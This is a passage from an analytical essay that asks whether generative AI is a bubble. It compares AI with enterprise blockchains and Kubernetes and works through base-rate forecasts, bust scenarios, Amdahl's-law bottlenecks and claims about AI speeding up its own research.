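| Use | Low for company record-keeping, high for trading and for holding digital dollars | Standard where companies run many containers, though under half of organisations ran any in 2023 | 1.2 billion weekly users at OpenAI alone; about 39 percent of American employees use it at work in a given week |
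| Value to the user | Seldom worth the extra cost over a database; considerable for people who can't easily get dollars | High for large, changing systems; often too low for small, steady ones | Saves about 2 percent of working hours; nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity |
| Money invested against money earned | Large losses on company projects, large profits for stablecoin issuers | A $2.5 billion market in 2024, from which Docker gained little | Revenue is growing very fast but is far below capital spending |
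| Dated forecasts against outcomes | Mostly missed | Adoption forecast missed, revenue forecast apparently exceeded | Enthusiasts often too early, sceptics wrong about progress, the largest forecasts not yet due |

Investors have much more at stake in generative AI than they had in blockchains or Kubernetes. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total.

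### Why the outcomes differed

TradeLens was of little use to an exporter until shipping lines, ports and customs offices had also joined. If ten companies each have an 80 percent chance of joining and decide independently, all ten will join only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). A company can install Kubernetes on its own, and a person can use ChatGPT alone, so AI is unlikely to fail for lack of partners. But the larger gains depend on other people, as Dillon and colleagues' study of office workers suggested, so we should expect personal use to spread much faster than company-wide benefits, as it has so far.

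Cheaper substitutes also hurt the earlier technologies. An ordinary database could do most of what enterprise blockchains offered, and 37signals replaced Kubernetes with a simple tool of its own. The usual alternative to AI is a person's time, which is expensive, so demand for AI should last. But customers can replace any one company's model with a rival's. Suppose an AI tool saves a law firm $1,000 a month and costs $100 a month to run. A sole supplier might charge $700, but several equally good suppliers would undercut one another until the price was not far above $100, and the law firm would keep most of the benefit. This suggests that AI will be heavily used but that the companies that make it will earn thin profits.

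ASX took five years to find out that its new system wouldn't work, whereas a programmer can run AI-written code within seconds. Quick checks help developers improve the models and help buyers choose them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model rewrites a program to run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Progress is slower on work that is harder to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work, and reports that expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents.

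The value of AI should therefore become clear first in programming and mathematics, while companies that use it for business strategy may still disagree about the results years from now. Even in programming, it is easier to check the code than to measure the tool's value, as METR's first experiment with developers showed.

Continued improvement helps only if it removes whatever is holding people back. A common complaint about Kubernetes was that it was hard to run, and managed services made it easier. A faster blockchain would not have made Maersk's competitors share their data. Better AI models can fix unreliable answers, but they can't by themselves fix a company's poor records or get its departments to reorganise. Because the models change so quickly, a buyer's verdict on AI also goes out of date much sooner than a verdict on Kubernetes would.

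It is easy to find four features that explain two finished cases, so they need testing on other technologies, and they don't explain those very well. Social media is useless to someone whose friends haven't joined, yet The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* lists it among the technologies that spread without a bust. A virtual-reality headset works for one person, who can judge it in minutes, and headsets have kept improving, yet few people use them. Smith (2025) notes in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* that Meta spent $77 billion on its virtual world before turning away from it. The four features can suggest where AI will run into trouble, but not how likely it is to succeed.

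### A worked example: starting from the base rate

By The Economist's rough estimate, four in ten technologies that enter the trough recover. Someone who knows only that generative AI is in the trough could start there and then adjust for the fact that its use is rising. The rule for adjusting is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the technology will recover / chance of the evidence if it won't)

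1. A 40 percent chance of recovery means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3.
2. Assume that use rises during the trough for 90 percent of the technologies that recover and for 30 percent of those that don't. Both figures are invented. They make rising use three times as likely for a technology that will recover.
3. Multiplying the odds by three gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1.
4. The new estimate is two in three, or about 67 percent.

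The result depends heavily on the invented figures. The estimate would be 50 percent if use also rose for 60 percent of the technologies that never recovered, and 87 percent if it rose for 9 percent of them.

Growing revenue and a growing number of business customers come largely from the same growth in use as the earlier evidence. Multiplying by three for each of them would raise the estimate to about 95 percent, but it would count one fact three times.

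A larger problem with the example is that The Economist counted a technology as recovered if it came into widespread use, and more than a billion people already use generative AI. By that definition, 67 percent is much too low. It is still uncertain whether most companies will gain enough to justify the cost and whether investors will get their money back. Nobody seems to have counted how often either happens with technologies in the trough.

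### Which technologies should AI be compared with?

The starting figure also depends on the reference class, the group of cases a forecaster counts. That class could be all hyped technologies, only business software, or only AI's own history.

AI has been through booms, often called summers, and slumps, called winters. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people now tend to exaggerate how widespread such optimism was. It came mainly from a few prominent researchers, while others, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were more cautious. In 1966 an American report found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed.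 A critical report in Britain in 1973 led to deep funding cuts there too.

Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems. Companies bought specialized computers to run them, but by 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines could do the job, and the market for specialized computers collapsed. The second AI winter lasted into the 1990s.

A forecaster could count this history as two booms that both failed. With so few cases, a common rule for estimating the next result is

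(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

which gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 percent. Another forecaster could say that AI is a single technology that eventually succeeded after half a century. The same rule then gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 percent. The table applies the evidence from the worked example to each starting figure.

| Reference class | Starting chance | After the evidence of rising use |
|---|---|---|
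| All technologies in the trough | 40% | 67% |
| Business software (an assumed figure) | 60% | 82% |
| AI's earlier booms, counted as two failures | 25% | 50% |
| AI's history, counted as one slow success | 67% | 86% |

The figure for business software is a guess, meant to reflect successes such as cloud computing and software as a service. The two figures for AI's history, 50 and 86 percent, come from counting the same events in different ways.

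I don't think the AI winters are a good reference class for predicting whether people will keep using AI. The earlier booms relied heavily on government grants and a small number of corporate buyers, so a few officials could end them by changing their minds. Today's AI has a very large number of ordinary users, who would still have their chatbots after a stock-market crash. The winters are more useful as a warning about predicted dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this was still roughly two decades away, as such forecasts have often been.

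Some forecasters avoid reference classes and instead model how AI itself develops, an approach called the inside view, but their forecasts still disagree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares two such models of when AI will have an impact like that of the industrial revolution. One, from 2020, gave a median date of 2052. The other, from 2023, built on the first model's estimates of how much computing was needed and gave a date of 2043.

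### Is AI another blockchain?

Pollock and Williams advise researchers to study hype without first deciding whether it is true. They would follow a claim for years to see who makes it, who finds it credible and how people revise it, because the same promise may mislead some investors and help others to cooperate. This is good advice for debates about AI, where people often call a claim hype before asking what would count against it. But a company deciding whether to buy must eventually judge the claim.

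*VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts public talk about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is going). Separating these also helps because a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is probably the best-known case against AI hype. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many kinds of ordinary automation, and that chatbots generate text without thinking. They say companies use the hype to justify taking people's data and work, and to replace human services with cheaper substitutes. They accept that some limited uses, such as pattern recognition, are real.

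The evidence is against AI going the way of enterprise blockchains. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Global Rift, and enterprise blockchains never found paying customers on that scale. Smith argues that people try a useless technology and then stop using it, whereas most people who try AI find some reason to keep using it. Payment is stronger evidence of usefulness than use of a free chatbot, although nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers. A model that can prove a mathematical conjecture is also useful whether or not it thinks. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cited Census figures that seemed to show large companies losing interest in AI, but these turned out to be a false alarm.

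Much of Bender and Hanna's case doesn't depend on AI failing. They say automation makes jobs worse more often than it eliminates them, for example by adding surveillance and unpaid checking, and a technology that works well can do that too. Their advice to ask exactly what a system automates, and why, would have been useful to buyers of enterprise blockchains.

### A build-out, a bust and a slow revival

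Noah Smith, an economics writer, told The Economist that AI would follow the usual course. Companies would build expensive infrastructure, there would be a huge bust when people realised they didn't know how to use AI productively, and a slow revival would follow as they worked it out. In his 2025 essay he described three routes to a bust:

1. AI turns out to be of little use, like virtual reality. Smith thinks this unlikely.
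2. AI is very valuable, but the value arrives after the debts fall due, as happened to American railways in 1873.
3. AI is valuable and spreads fast, but competition leaves its makers with small profits, as in the airline business.

The railway version looks more plausible than it did when Smith wrote. Global Rift quotes an estimate by the bond manager PIMCO that capital spending will take about 94 percent of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40 percent in 2023. If cash flow fell 10 percent below expectations, the companies would be $4 short for every $100 they had expected, and would have to borrow more or build less. In 2023, the same shortfall would have left them $50 after capital spending. Global Rift predicts that the test will come in 2027 and 2028, when debts need refinancing and computing contracts fall due.

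The investor Ruchir Sharma also expects a bust. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Foreign Affairs article, he thinks rising interest rates in the bond market could trigger it. Many of the world's roughly 70,000 AI start-ups would disappear, a few survivors would continue developing the technology, and the productivity gains might take decades to appear.

However, AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the railway comparison would suggest. The journalist Derek Thompson had expected AI to follow the pattern described by the economist Carlota Perez, in which a bubble comes before a golden age. In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), he explains that he became less sure after new AI agents doubled Anthropic's revenue in two months. The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom he interviewed, still called AI a bubble. Thompson's summary of the interview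 describes a possible "sugar high", in which growth slows sharply once most programmers have adopted the tools. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same in November as in September, which fits that idea, but Anthropic grew 47 percent in a single quarter and has not yet shown such a slowdown.

The airline version could come true even if revenue keeps growing. In a repost of Smith's essay, the economist Brad DeLong expects the technology giants to give away "good-enough substitutes" rather than let OpenAI or anyone else dominate. Microsoft did this to the browser company Netscape in the 1990s. Google can afford to offer a free chatbot to protect its advertising business, but OpenAI has no comparable business.

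Smith's forecast conflates a bust for investors with a slump in use. Investors could easily lose a lot of money, but there is little sign that people will stop using AI, so use may not need to revive. The forecast also has no date, so a crash in 2035 would still fit it. Smith seems less certain now. He discussed a possible bust with the technology writer Azeem Azhar in November, in *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (2026), and didn't think they had reached any firm conclusions.

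### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that happens. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. In medicine, for example, they say AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could safely speed up the trials, rather than treating the delay as a reason to dismiss AI.

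A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much such a bottleneck matters. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test. If AI makes discovery 12 times as fast, discovery takes three months, but the total falls only from 10 years to seven and a quarter, which makes the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. Dario Amodei, who expects far more dramatic change, cited the same law in May 2026 when discussing AI's effect on jobs, according to Fortune (2026).

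So far, this view fits the evidence better than the others, since the time AI saves American workers has grown far more slowly than the models have improved. Old programs slowed the adoption of Kubernetes in a similar way, because they took years to move.

New companies could weaken the argument, because they don't have old habits to change. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If so, start-ups may take customers from slower rivals. That could happen quickly in software, but it would be slower in medicine, where a start-up has to run the same clinical trials as everybody else.

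Slow institutions could also become an excuse for any disappointing result, so a prediction with a date is useful here. According to an abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, while its economic impact becomes comparable to the internet's.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

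In every earlier case, people had to improve the technology themselves. Amodei and others argue that AI is different because it can help to build its successor. If an AI system could do this entirely by itself, each generation could produce a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) says that many people in the field expect this to lead to perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade.

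Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the feedback isn't completely new, but a loop that no longer needed the engineers would be. That matters because, by Amdahl's law, the work people still do limits the overall speed-up. If AI does 90 percent of AI research 50 times as fast, the whole process is about 8.5 times as fast, and it can never be more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI becomes. If people still have to do 30 percent, the process is only about 3.2 times as fast. If they have to do nothing, the limit disappears, although the research would still need chips and electricity.

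Anthropic's evidence suggests that people's share of the work is shrinking. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey, the median respondent from its research teams estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four.

Anthropic also tested judgement, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made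 poor decisions, this doesn't show that the models have better judgement overall.

Narayanan replies that automating tasks is very different from making progress faster. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. They release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are much better off, and they still need engineers. He also warns that researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports wider doubts. Anthropic itself accepts that progress could stall for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, but thinks this unlikely.

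*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes ways to tell whether AI is still an ordinary technology. One is whether simple trends still predict its performance. METR's time horizons used to double about every seven months but now take about half as long, so anyone who had extended the old trend would have badly underestimated recent models. Another test is whether shortages of computing power, energy and data still limit progress. They do, since Microsoft couldn't build data centres as fast as it planned this year. The first test suggests that AI is no longer an ordinary technology, but the second suggests that it still is.

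The history of blockchains and Kubernetes can't settle this argument, because neither technology did research on itself. It is still relevant to how quickly a hospital or a bank would put a much better model to use. Amodei's forecast is specific enough to check. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he has since called for laws that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. If governments pass them and the forecast fails, it will be hard to tell whether the technology fell short or the laws worked.
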